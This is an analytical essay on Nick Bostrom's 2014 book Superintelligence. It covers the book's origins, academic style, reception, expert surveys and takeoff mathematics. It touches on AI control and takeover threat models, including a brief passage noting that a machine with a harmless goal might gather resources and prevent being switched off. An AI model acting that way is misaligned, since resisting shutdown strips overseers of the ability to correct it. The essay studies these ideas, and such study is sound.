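# Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): Its Academic Style and Its Reception by Technologists, Executives and Policymakers

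## The book, its author and the question of its success

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain in July 2014. Bostrom argues that machines may one day far exceed people in general intelligence, that they could advance quickly from roughly human ability to something much greater, and that nobody yet knows how to control such machines. Even a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning a game, might find it useful to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off.

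Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book within a year of its publication. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reported that by 2015 he was travelling almost monthly to give talks, including at Google's headquarters and before a presidential commission in Washington. The book's main ideas were not new, and Khatchadourian instead credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a disorderly body of thought from the margins of academic life, much of which Bostrom had first met two decades earlier. A small circle of enthusiasts had been making the case to one another since the 1990s, which raises the question of why it reached executives and officials when it did, and in this form.

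### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, began an interview with him from this definition. Breadth is the most important part of it. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches, then beat its human opponents in a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. Eurisko was better than people at one thing and useless at nearly everything else, so it was nowhere near a superintelligence. Because the definition concerns only performance, a machine could meet it without consciousness or emotion.

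An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its standard form in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in his first chapter. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of Bostrom's book is about that condition. Good seems to have regarded his speculations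 as tentative. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who knew him, told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his ideas "partly baked", and that it was strange to see outsiders treating this one as scripture.

The word "singularity" has a looser history. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quoted a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, tied the word to machines in 1993, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* became a best-seller in 2005, the singularity meant people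 merging with their machines, and he supported the forecast with curves of exponential growth in many technologies. A cosmic version, which descends from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, comes close to religious prophecy. A reader could accept von Neumann's remark about the pace of change and still reject all of Vinge's claims about superhuman machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drops the word and keeps "intelligence explosion".

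Bostrom's first audience for these ideas consisted mainly of transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. The biologist Julian Huxley appears to have coined "transhumanism" in 1957. By Bostrom's account, some transhumanists thought a singularity was likely, while others expected that progress in AI would bring no very sudden change.

### From the Extropian list to Oxford

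According to the think tank IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the liveliest transhumanist forum of the 1990s was an email list that the Extropians, a libertarian group based in California, started in 1991. Its members argued about life extension, nanotechnology and the transfer of human minds to computers, and many wanted to build superintelligence to achieve the rest. Bostrom found the list in 1996, when he was a graduate student in London, and became an active participant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who was at first enthusiastic about AI and later alarmed by it, was also active on the list, as was Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom would later hire at Oxford.

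On 2 February 1998 Bostrom told the list about the World Transhumanist Association, a new body he had founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. The mission statement in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) gives its aim as turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Seven years later he described the purpose in similar terms, as a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism" without the cultishness that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association started a scholarly journal, which had become the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* by 2002, when Bostrom published a paper there introducing the term "existential risk" for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He was plainly seeking academic standing for these ideas sixteen years before *Superintelligence*, though this does not yet show that readers in 2014 responded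 to it.

Bostrom's career looked conventional on paper, but its subject matter was less so. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000, a lectureship at Yale until 2002, a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2003, the directorship of FHI from 2005 and a professorship from 2008. His dissertation centred on the "doomsday argument", which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last, and Khatchadourian writes that it baffled his advisers. He published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" as early as 1998, and two more papers in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, one on the motives an artificial agent would have and the other on how to confine one.

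FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to futurism and philanthropy. According to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of this paid for a few people to work at Bostrom's institute for three years. In the early years they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, with a smaller but growing amount of work on global catastrophes.

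### From chapter to book

*Superintelligence* began as a chapter on AI in a large book Bostrom was writing about existential risks. He had also sketched chapters on other dangers, including bioengineering and nanotechnology, but these came to seem less compelling to him as the AI chapter grew. He eventually pasted that chapter into a new file and continued writing it there.

Accounts differ slightly on when this happened. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom was already working on the larger book in 2009, when most researchers still thought advanced AI was a remote prospect. Ough places the start in the early 2010s, when money and confidence were returning to the field and FHI's staff had begun to think harder about machine learning. If the earlier date is right, Bostrom chose his subject before the AI boom and any good timing was luck, but if he started later, he was partly responding to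 the same events as his readers.

The trade magazine *The Bookseller* reported in November 2013 that Oxford University Press had acquired the book. The press had already published two volumes that Bostrom co-edited, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and *Human Enhancement* (2009). The hardback came out in Britain on 3 July 2014, according to The Portobello Bookshop. The American release date is 1 September in some records and 3 September in BulkBookstore's listing.

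The chapter titles changed before publication. An early listing from the Canadian branch of Oxford University Press gives the forthcoming book thirteen chapters, the fourth called "Singularity Dynamics". The USI Library catalogue confirms that the printed book has fifteen, and that the fourth is "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion". A closing chapter at one stage called "Nut-Cutting Time" became "Crunch time". Nobody involved seems to have explained the changes, but the new title for chapter 4 sounds much more like physics and fits Bostrom's decision to drop the word "singularity".

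Oxford University Press seems to have hoped for general readers from the start. Its Indian page for *Superintelligence* still carries the old chapter titles and promises that novel concepts "will be explained" to suit the general reader. The future tense suggests that this copy was written before publication. Trade data could suggest instead that the press published a monograph and was surprised by a hit, since BulkBookstore lists the hardback under "Professional and scholarly" and the 2016 paperback, at about half the price, under "General/trade".

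Khatchadourian called *Superintelligence* a "*Times* best-seller". Bostrom's curriculum vitae has "a *New York Times* bestseller", the press's page says much the same, and the website for his next major book, *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024), calls the earlier book's success a surprise, but none of these three sources names the list. The *New York Times* ranked *Superintelligence* 17th among best-selling science books for August 2014. (August fell before the official American publication date, so the sales were presumably of e-books or of copies that shops had put out early.) This was a real success for a demanding hardback from a university press, but a much smaller one than a place on the newspaper's weekly lists of all nonfiction, which the phrase "*Times* best-seller" brings to mind. Neither the press's page nor Bostrom's curriculum vitae gives the number of copies sold, so the August ranking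 is the firmest measure of early demand. Who bought the book therefore needs more explanation than how many people did.

### Four explanations

Bostrom's own remarks suggest that tone helped the book succeed. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that serious academics kept away for fear of being taken for one. If he was right, academic register (the vocabulary, hedging, citation and structure that mark a text as scholarship) may have removed an obstacle that the ideas alone could not. Readers who said the book's care or rigour moved them would support this. Experiments showing that people give more credit to a claim in scholarly prose than to the same claim in a popular style would be stronger evidence. However, the book is not uniformly sober. Khatchadourian noticed moments of "messianic urgency" in it, and Ough attributes its success partly to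 Bostrom's "knack for storytelling". It opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg before they have any idea how to tame an owl. Readers won over by the fable would not be evidence that academic register helped.

Bostrom's affiliation could have given the book credibility before anyone read the fable. The paperback's title page lists two Oxford directorships and an Oxford professorship under his name, and the publisher is a department of the same university. Evidence of this effect would be journalists and officials who led with "Oxford" when they passed the argument on, or a less favourable reception for people who made the same case from outside a university. Yudkowsky is the obvious comparison, since from 2005 he was publishing on the dangers of AI through a small Silicon Valley non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. But he lacked both a university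 post and an academic style, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one from that of the other.

Bostrom's position at Oxford cannot alone explain why his work drew attention in 2014, because he had been there since 2003, through what he called "long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all". The same is true of his academic tone, because he had been writing about superintelligence in academic journals since 1998.

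That objection would not apply if the book's argument were new, but this depends on what counts as new. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom did not intend a work of deep originality. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, was more impressed. He judged it "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive" than earlier discussion, which was scattered across conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. The two judgements are compatible, because a writer can be the first to organise known claims, and a busy reader may value that more than a new premise. To support the stronger explanation, that the book succeeded because its argument was new, one would want to find claims in it that nobody had published before, and then find influential readers repeating those claims in particular.

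Timing may also help explain the book's success. In 2009 Horvitz, as president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to consider the long-term consequences of their work. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur, and one of the organisers, Bart Selman, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In January 2015 Bostrom spoke at a meeting in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in which many prominent researchers called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Deep learning, a technique for training neural networks on very large quantities of data, rose to prominence between the two meetings. By 2015 Google's network misidentified 4.8 per cent of the pictures in a standard test, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

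This is the best before-and-after comparison available, but the book and new institutes with ties to Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also appeared between the two meetings. Some of the most striking progress came too late to explain the first wave of interest. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that machines able to describe the content of an image would require at least twenty more years of basic research. Google announced such a system a month later, but Musk had already endorsed the book by then. Kurzweil's sales in 2005 also weaken the timing explanation, since they show public interest in superhuman machines years before deep learning, although Kurzweil, unlike Bostrom, was offering good news.

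The four explanations are compatible. News of deep learning might have made an executive want a book on the subject, and the Oxford imprint might have settled which one to buy. If both were necessary for the purchase, it can't be divided into a share due to each. The importance of each explanation may also have varied by audience, with AI researchers waiting for results in their own field and officials caring more about who was speaking.

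Tone and affiliation are especially hard to separate in Bostrom's case because both go back to the search for academic respectability that he announced in 1998. The most informative comparisons are with people who had one without the other. Martin Rees, an eminent astrophysicist and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had the affiliation but published his own warning about AI in a London newspaper, the *Evening Standard*, in January 2015.

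## How the text presents its case

Chapter 1 of *Superintelligence* opens with economic history. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. By these figures, farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, which Bostrom gives as about two weeks. A pair of graphs on the next page shows world output staying flat for thousands of years and then rising almost vertically.

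Bostrom sets this material aside, though readers of Kurzweil would have recognized this kind of graph and might have expected a forecast to follow. He has already warned in the chapter's first paragraph that he does not "place much weight" on the pattern and that the book is not about exponential growth. Now he objects to the word "singularity", which he says people have used in too many senses and which has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He writes that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", because he will give stronger reasons later.

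Bostrom drops the word "singularity" because it is vague and because it has an unholy aura. Vagueness would bother any analytic philosopher, whoever the readers were, but the aura matters mainly to a writer who is thinking about how readers will react. He still credits people who used the word, calling Vinge's essay "seminal", and he keeps what he describes as the "singularity-related idea" of an intelligence explosion.

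It is hard to tell how calculated the passage was, since scholars often report a suggestive pattern and then point out how little it proves. But the order also affects readers, who see the graph before they learn that Bostrom does not argue from graphs. He handles the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 in much the same way. Automated trading programs selling to one another helped wipe a trillion dollars off the American stock market in a few minutes, though most of the loss was soon recovered. Bostrom calls the story a digression, because the programs were not intelligent and the threat they created is "fundamentally different" from the one that concerns him, but he then draws three lessons from it for his own subject. One is that a program may carry out a sensible-looking instruction "with iron-clad logical consistency" after the assumption behind the instruction has failed.

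### Endnotes, boxes and hedges

Most of the chapter looks like scholarship. It has 84 endnotes in 25 pages. Bostrom includes a table rating programs in twelve games, from "superhuman" at chess to "very strong amateur" at Go, and notes that a chess program "plays chess; it can do no other". He also tells the history of AI as a series of disappointments. He writes that forecasters in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by one year per year ever since. He calls twenty years a "sweet spot" for forecasters, near enough to get attention and about as long as the rest of their careers. A sceptic who planned to criticise AI forecasts in this way would find that Bostrom had already done so with more wit.

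One of the chapter's boxes describes an ideal reasoner, the "optimal Bayesian agent". The agent starts with a probability for every way the world could be, and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. It also gives each possible world a utility, a number that reflects how much it prefers that world, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom states this rule in words. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*) over all possible worlds *w*, where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of a world given the action and U(*w*) is its utility. No real computer could do this sum, because even a screen of a million pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects to happen in the observable universe.

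Bostrom uses sand to explain how an agent learns. Each possible world is an area on a large sheet of paper, and the agent's belief is a layer of sand spread over it. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent clears the sand from those areas and spreads it over the rest. Readers can follow this without any mathematics, though those who know some can see the theory behind it. The explanation is in a box that little else in chapter 1 depends on, but it gets readers used to thinking of a machine as something with a utility function.

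A reviewer for the website Doof Media wrote that in a typical section of the book, Bostrom states a position, runs quickly through the arguments for it and refers the reader to a fuller treatment elsewhere. The reviewer praised Bostrom for giving the ideas of a disreputable field "all the trappings of reputability". However, the reviewer had been worrying about AI for a decade and needed no convincing, so this is one sympathetic reader's theory of how the endnotes would affect other people.

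Bostrom also sorts things into kinds. Ough compares him to a cartographer who turns vague concepts into categories. Khatchadourian had made the same comparison ten years earlier, but he sensed an argument developing beneath the categories, "and perhaps a fear of being forthright about it". A taxonomy does let an author hold back. An author who lists slow, moderate and fast transitions to superintelligence, and gives a formula for their speed, can discuss the alarming one at length as one possibility among several, without first having to predict it.

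The book's most quoted hedge is in the preface: "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." Khatchadourian found that an endnote to this sentence contains the line "I don't know which ones." The blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a reader's selection of favourite extracts, begins with the hedge. Bostrom also apologises in the preface for the "unsightly smudge" of "possibly", "might" and "it seems" that he has left across the text, and insists that he placed each qualifier deliberately.

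The admission is disarming, and there is no reason to doubt it, but it weakens the argument less than one might expect. Bostrom writes in chapter 1 that an intelligence explosion would deserve "the utmost seriousness" even if people knew that its probability was moderately small. So a reader can reject many of his points and still accept that somebody should work on the problem. The hedges also sit beside very large claims. The *Financial Times*, in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), picked out his description of the problem as "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". "Quite possibly" makes the sentence defensible, but most people would remember the rest of it.

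Bostrom hedges less when he writes about other people. He says the founders of AI mostly did not consider that their work might be risky, and that they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote with the philosopher Vincent Müller, describes a poll that fits awkwardly with this claim. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists. One of the questions concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.

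### The fable and the bomb

Superintelligence opens with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests, a flock decides to find an owl chick to help with the work and watch for the cat. Only Scronkfinkle, "a one-eyed sparrow with a fretful temperament", wants to study owl-taming first. The elder, Pastus, replies that taming an owl sounds even harder than finding an egg, so they should start with the egg, and the flock flies off. The two or three sparrows who stay behind soon find that taming is as hard as Pastus said, because they have no owl to practise on. They keep working, afraid that the others will return with an egg before anyone has solved "the control problem".

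That last phrase is the book's own technical term, and the story nearly summarizes its argument. The sparrows disagree about which of two jobs to do first. Bostrom even gives Pastus a serious objection to early safety research, that nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist yet. The names and the "Pavilion of Unlimited Grain" keep the tone light, so a reader may not notice how much the story assumes before the analysis begins, in particular that the owl will be dangerous and that the flock will probably find one.

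Oxford University Press chose the fable rather than a more academic passage as the extract for its blog in August 2014, publishing it as Bostrom (2014), *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. The book's cover has an owl on it.

Near the end of the book, Bostrom compares humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to "small children playing with a bomb". The children do not know when it will go off, but if they hold it to their ears they can hear "a faint ticking sound". Khatchadourian and the *Financial Times* both quoted the comparison. Two articles are a small sample, but both repeated a vivid image rather than the book's plainest and most scholarly prose. Khatchadourian also complained that some passages were too speculative to take seriously, citing a sentence in which Bostrom imagines people working out that a future AI's IQ will be 6,455 and asks "then what?" On its own, the line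 reads at least as easily as a joke about how little anyone would learn from such a number. Bostrom's jokes are sometimes dry enough to miss, though he had tried stand-up comedy as a graduate student, when he was thinking about how to communicate better.

"Academic tone" is therefore only a rough label for the book's style. An admirer who praises its rigour may be responding to quite different pages from one who vividly remembers the fable about the owl.

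### The same subject in 2003

Bostrom had written about superintelligence many times before the book. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) covered much of the same material in six pages. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and gives social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity as examples. The book's definition is slightly more restrained. It replaces "vastly" with "greatly", compares superintelligence with humans rather than with the best human brains, and omits the examples.

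The examples presented alongside the idea changed more. In 2003 Bostrom listed eight technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. They included ending ageing and disease, controlling human moods, transferring minds to computers and the "reanimation of cryonics patients", people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of revival. An Extropian of the 1990s would have recognised most of the list. None of these four appears in the main text of the book's first chapter. The chapter's examples of what AI can do include hearing aids, spam filters, airline reservations and help with diagnosing breast cancer.

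In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years", and he called this possibility the "singularity hypothesis". The book still considers this possibility but avoids the word "singularity".

Bostrom's vocabulary seems to have changed more than his beliefs. In 2015 Khatchadourian noticed a band around his ankle with the contact details of Alcor, the Arizona company that will freeze his body. Bostrom also kept some transhumanist interests in the book. He told Fitch that he gave a chapter to whole-brain emulation, the copying of an individual human brain in software, because he placed some probability on machines reaching general intelligence that way. The book treats emulation as one technical route to machine intelligence, whereas in 2003 uploading was one of the hoped-for benefits.

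Bostrom's 2003 paper already had much of the book's academic manner. It has definitions, notes and plenty of qualifications, and he calls it "a cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. He also argues there that the prospect of superintelligence would deserve serious consideration even if there were only a small chance of it happening soon. So if academic register made the difference in 2014, the qualifications and notes are unlikely to be the reason. Dropping the material on cryonics patients and the singularity is a more likely explanation. But a six-page paper in a conference series and a long book from a famous press differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

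### Surveys in place of trend lines

Bostrom also changed his evidence about timing. In 2003 he wrote that several authors expected superintelligence within a few decades, perhaps because of growing hardware performance. This is close to the trend-line reasoning he sets aside in the 2014 book, where he relies on polls of experts, chiefly the one he and Müller ran in 2012 and 2013.

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to fill in a short online questionnaire. The main question was by what years there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-term effect on humanity would be.

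| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
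| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

For all groups combined, the median years were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. The second figure excludes 28 of the 170 respondents, who said the probability would never reach 90 per cent. Including them would have made the median later.

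Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid terms that would tie their questionnaire to particular groups or opinions, such as "singularity". They also avoided "human-level", because it was an elusive notion that "generates resistance", and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. In the book, however, Bostrom spells out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", using the term they had kept out of the questionnaire. Their precautions were also incomplete, since the letter to the most-cited authors gave the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

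Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, think the surveys bring back the singularitarian ideas that Bostrom had set aside. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they accept that polling experts is respectable social science, but argue that these ideas were so widespread among people who worked on AI that the answers probably depended on them. In their view, Bostrom hid this influence when he replaced Kurzweil's curves with a table of medians, and gave the predictions "an air of scientific credibility". They point out that people who think the question is silly tend not to answer it, that only 31 per cent replied, and that about 68 per cent of the replies came from people who had attended conferences run by the pollsters.

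Müller and Bostrom knew about the problem. They printed a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They also wrote again to press 28 people who had not replied, and got three more responses. The two from the most-cited authors gave earlier dates than the rest of their group, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies cannot show much. They say they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

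The table allows a rough test of the objection. If singularitarian enthusiasm had produced the early dates, the most-cited authors should have given much later ones, since they were mostly senior technical researchers and Müller and Bostrom assumed that few of them had heard of either pollster. Their median was 2050. The overall median of 2040 matches that of the artificial general intelligence conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The choice of groups may therefore have brought the date forward by about ten years, but not by much more unless the 71 prominent authors who did not reply thought very differently from the 29 who did.

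The choice of groups affected the estimates of danger more than the dates. People from the artificial general intelligence conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 24 per cent on average, while the most-cited authors put it at 8 per cent. Fisher and Severini concentrate on the dates, but their criticism would have been stronger if applied to the estimates of danger.

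Two other details count in their favour. Bostrom writes in the book that the results agree with those of other surveys, yet his paper with Müller includes a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College with quite different results. Asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 of 123 participants chose "more than 50 years" or "never". The question was stricter, which may explain much of the gap. Müller and Bostrom also warn that people tend to predict AI "in 25 years or so" regardless of when they are asked. Their own combined median, 2040, was 27 years away when they finished polling. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later addressed one of the weaknesses by surveying 2,778 researchers chosen because they had published in leading AI venues, though people who find the question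 foolish can still ignore a survey of that size.

This matters little, because little of the book rests on the dates. Bostrom states in the preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date with precision. In chapter 1 he tells readers to take the surveys with "some grains of salt", and he thinks the respondents were too confident that human-level machines would arrive this century. They gave superintelligence only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of HLMI. Bostrom expects a quicker transition than they did, and thinks extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely. His main argument concerns the speed and outcome of that transition, where he disagrees with the respondents, so he could not have based it on the survey.

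Fisher and Severini also make Bostrom's conclusion sound firmer than it is. They say he concludes that human-level machine intelligence is "likely" by the middle of the century, if not considerably sooner. Bostrom wrote that it "may be reasonable to believe" that such intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by then, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner "or much later". Since two careful critics dropped so many of these qualifiers, a busy executive would probably have dropped some too. Their summary is closer to what Müller and Bostrom write at the end of their paper, that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades".

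Fisher and Severini are more convincing about what the surveys did for the book's image. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific but still reported a fifty-fifty chance of human-level AI by 2050. When he asked Bostrom what to make of the figures, Bostrom said it was "not a ridiculous prospect" that this could happen within the lifetime of people now alive. Bostrom had said almost the same in 2003, when he saw no good reason to treat the chance of superintelligence within "the lifespan of some people alive today" as negligible. He already held this opinion, and the polls gave him a better source to cite for it than a hardware trend.

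### Bostrom on his aims and his readers

When Bostrom spoke to Khatchadourian about "cranks", he was partly complaining about standards. He listed popular media, science fiction and the retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and so "will write a popular book and pontificate". He thought newcomers had to compare themselves with that level of rigour, and that this kept academics away.

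Bostrom told Fitch that he had wanted to draw attention to the risk, to break the control problem into pieces that people could study, and to give a more realistic picture of humanity's future to anyone who wanted one. He said that he "didn't really have a target audience in mind" and had imagined his reader as "an earlier version of myself", asking what he would once have found useful. He also said that he avoids the word "exponential" because people now use it to mean "fast", and that his "attempts at poetic wording" were meant to get readers to look beyond what was immediately in front of them.

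The two statements can both be true, since a writer may know why academics avoid a subject and still write the book he would have liked to read. When Bostrom was a graduate student, his adviser in Stockholm used to fill the margins of his papers with "not clear". A book written for his younger self would naturally include definitions, and that is enough to explain much of the academic apparatus.

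But that student had also joined the Extropian list. He would not have minded the word "singularity" or needed reassurance that the author was not relying on Kurzweil's sort of graph, so those passages are for warier readers. The second aim Bostrom described to Fitch also suggests that he had other readers in mind. He explained it with the question "How could you produce academic research on this topic?", which only academics or their funders would need answered. Most likely, he chose the book's contents to suit himself and adjusted its presentation for people who might otherwise have dismissed it.

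Bostrom gave both interviews after the book had succeeded, when he could easily have made his motives sound neater than they were. The questionnaire is better evidence because its form is dated September 2012, nearly two years before the book was published. By then, he and Müller were already choosing their terms with hostile readers in mind.

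## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its sources

In chapters 2 to 5, Bostrom argues in three steps that an intelligence explosion is possible and could decide who controls the future. First, there are several ways to build a machine as intelligent as a person, so somebody will probably manage it eventually. Second, that machine may then become vastly more intelligent than any person in a short time. Third, if it does, the project that built it may get so far ahead that no rival can catch up. The third step depends heavily on how fast the second happens, so most of the difficulty and nearly all the mathematics are in chapter 4.

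### Five paths to superintelligence

Chapter 2 covers five routes to superintelligence: ordinary AI, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement (chiefly by selecting embryos), implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom thinks implants are unlikely to succeed, and expects embryo selection and better organisations to produce weak forms of superintelligence at best. Both would still speed up progress on AI by making scientists cleverer or better organised. Because there are several routes, an obstacle on one need not stop progress altogether.

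Bostrom is cautious about how soon this might happen. Some writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to do so within this century. Bostrom estimates the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in a single year at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in September 2013 performed about 3.4 × 10^16. He writes that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap, though by his own figure of a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, it would just reach the bottom of the range.

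A deliberate search for intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Bostrom cannot tell whether this would make the task a hundred thousand or 10^25 times easier. Because of a selection effect, the appearance of intelligent life on Earth is also weak evidence about how hard it is to produce. However rarely such life evolves, the people who ask about it will always live on a planet where it did. Bostrom concludes that evolutionary arguments provide little information about the difficulty or date of human-level AI.

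### The takeoff formula

In Bostrom's terms, a takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to the usual books and computers, and ends when its ability vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. He fixes both standards at their 2014 level.

A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties and for universities to train experts. A moderate one would last months or years, so people would have to make do with the institutions they already had. A fast one would be over in minutes, hours or days, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". Bostrom admits that a slow takeoff may strike readers as the most probable, since a change of this size at the other two speeds "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". Even so, he expects a takeoff to be explosive if it happens at all, and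 he sets out his reasons with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved, so when it is high, a lot of work brings a small gain. Recalcitrance can change as the work proceeds, just as a jigsaw puzzle is easy at the edges, harder in the middle, and easy again for the last few pieces. The formula has the same form as Newton's rule that acceleration equals force divided by mass, in keeping with the word "kinetics" in the chapter's title.

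Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low when a machine reaches human level. Its owners could buy more hardware, and a million dollars could give a program that ran on one personal computer thousands of times as much computing power. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding at a computer's speed might master the Library of Congress within weeks. Researchers might also lack only one key insight, and the machine could leap past human level when they found it.

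Bostrom takes another reason from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that included mice, the "village idiot" and Einstein might be almost in the same place, though people think of them as opposite ends. An AI that had taken decades to surpass a mouse could then go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a month.

Optimization power would probably rise as well. A promising machine would attract money and researchers, and later it might do much of the work of improving itself. Bostrom uses "the crossover" to mean the point at which the machine contributes more to that work than everyone else does. From then on, every gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

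### Exponential growth and a singularity

The effect of this feedback depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the system supplies all its own optimization power, so that the effort *O* equals its intelligence *I*, measured in units where *I* starts at 1. If recalcitrance *R* stays at 10 years, intelligence grows at a rate of *I*/10 per year, like money earning 10 per cent annual interest, compounded continuously. After *t* years, *I* = e^(*t*/10), so intelligence doubles about every 6.9 years (10 times the natural logarithm of 2).

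If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that *R* = 10/*I*, a system twice as intelligent applies twice the effort to a task half as hard and improves four times as fast. The rate of growth is *I*²/10, which gives *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/10). Intelligence reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 10 at year 9, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. At year 10 the formula divides by zero, so intelligence has no finite value.

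The table adds a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after *t* years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: 10 × *I* | 1 + *t*/10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Constant: 10 | e^(*t*/10) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Falls: 10/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*/10) | 2.0 | 10 | no finite value |

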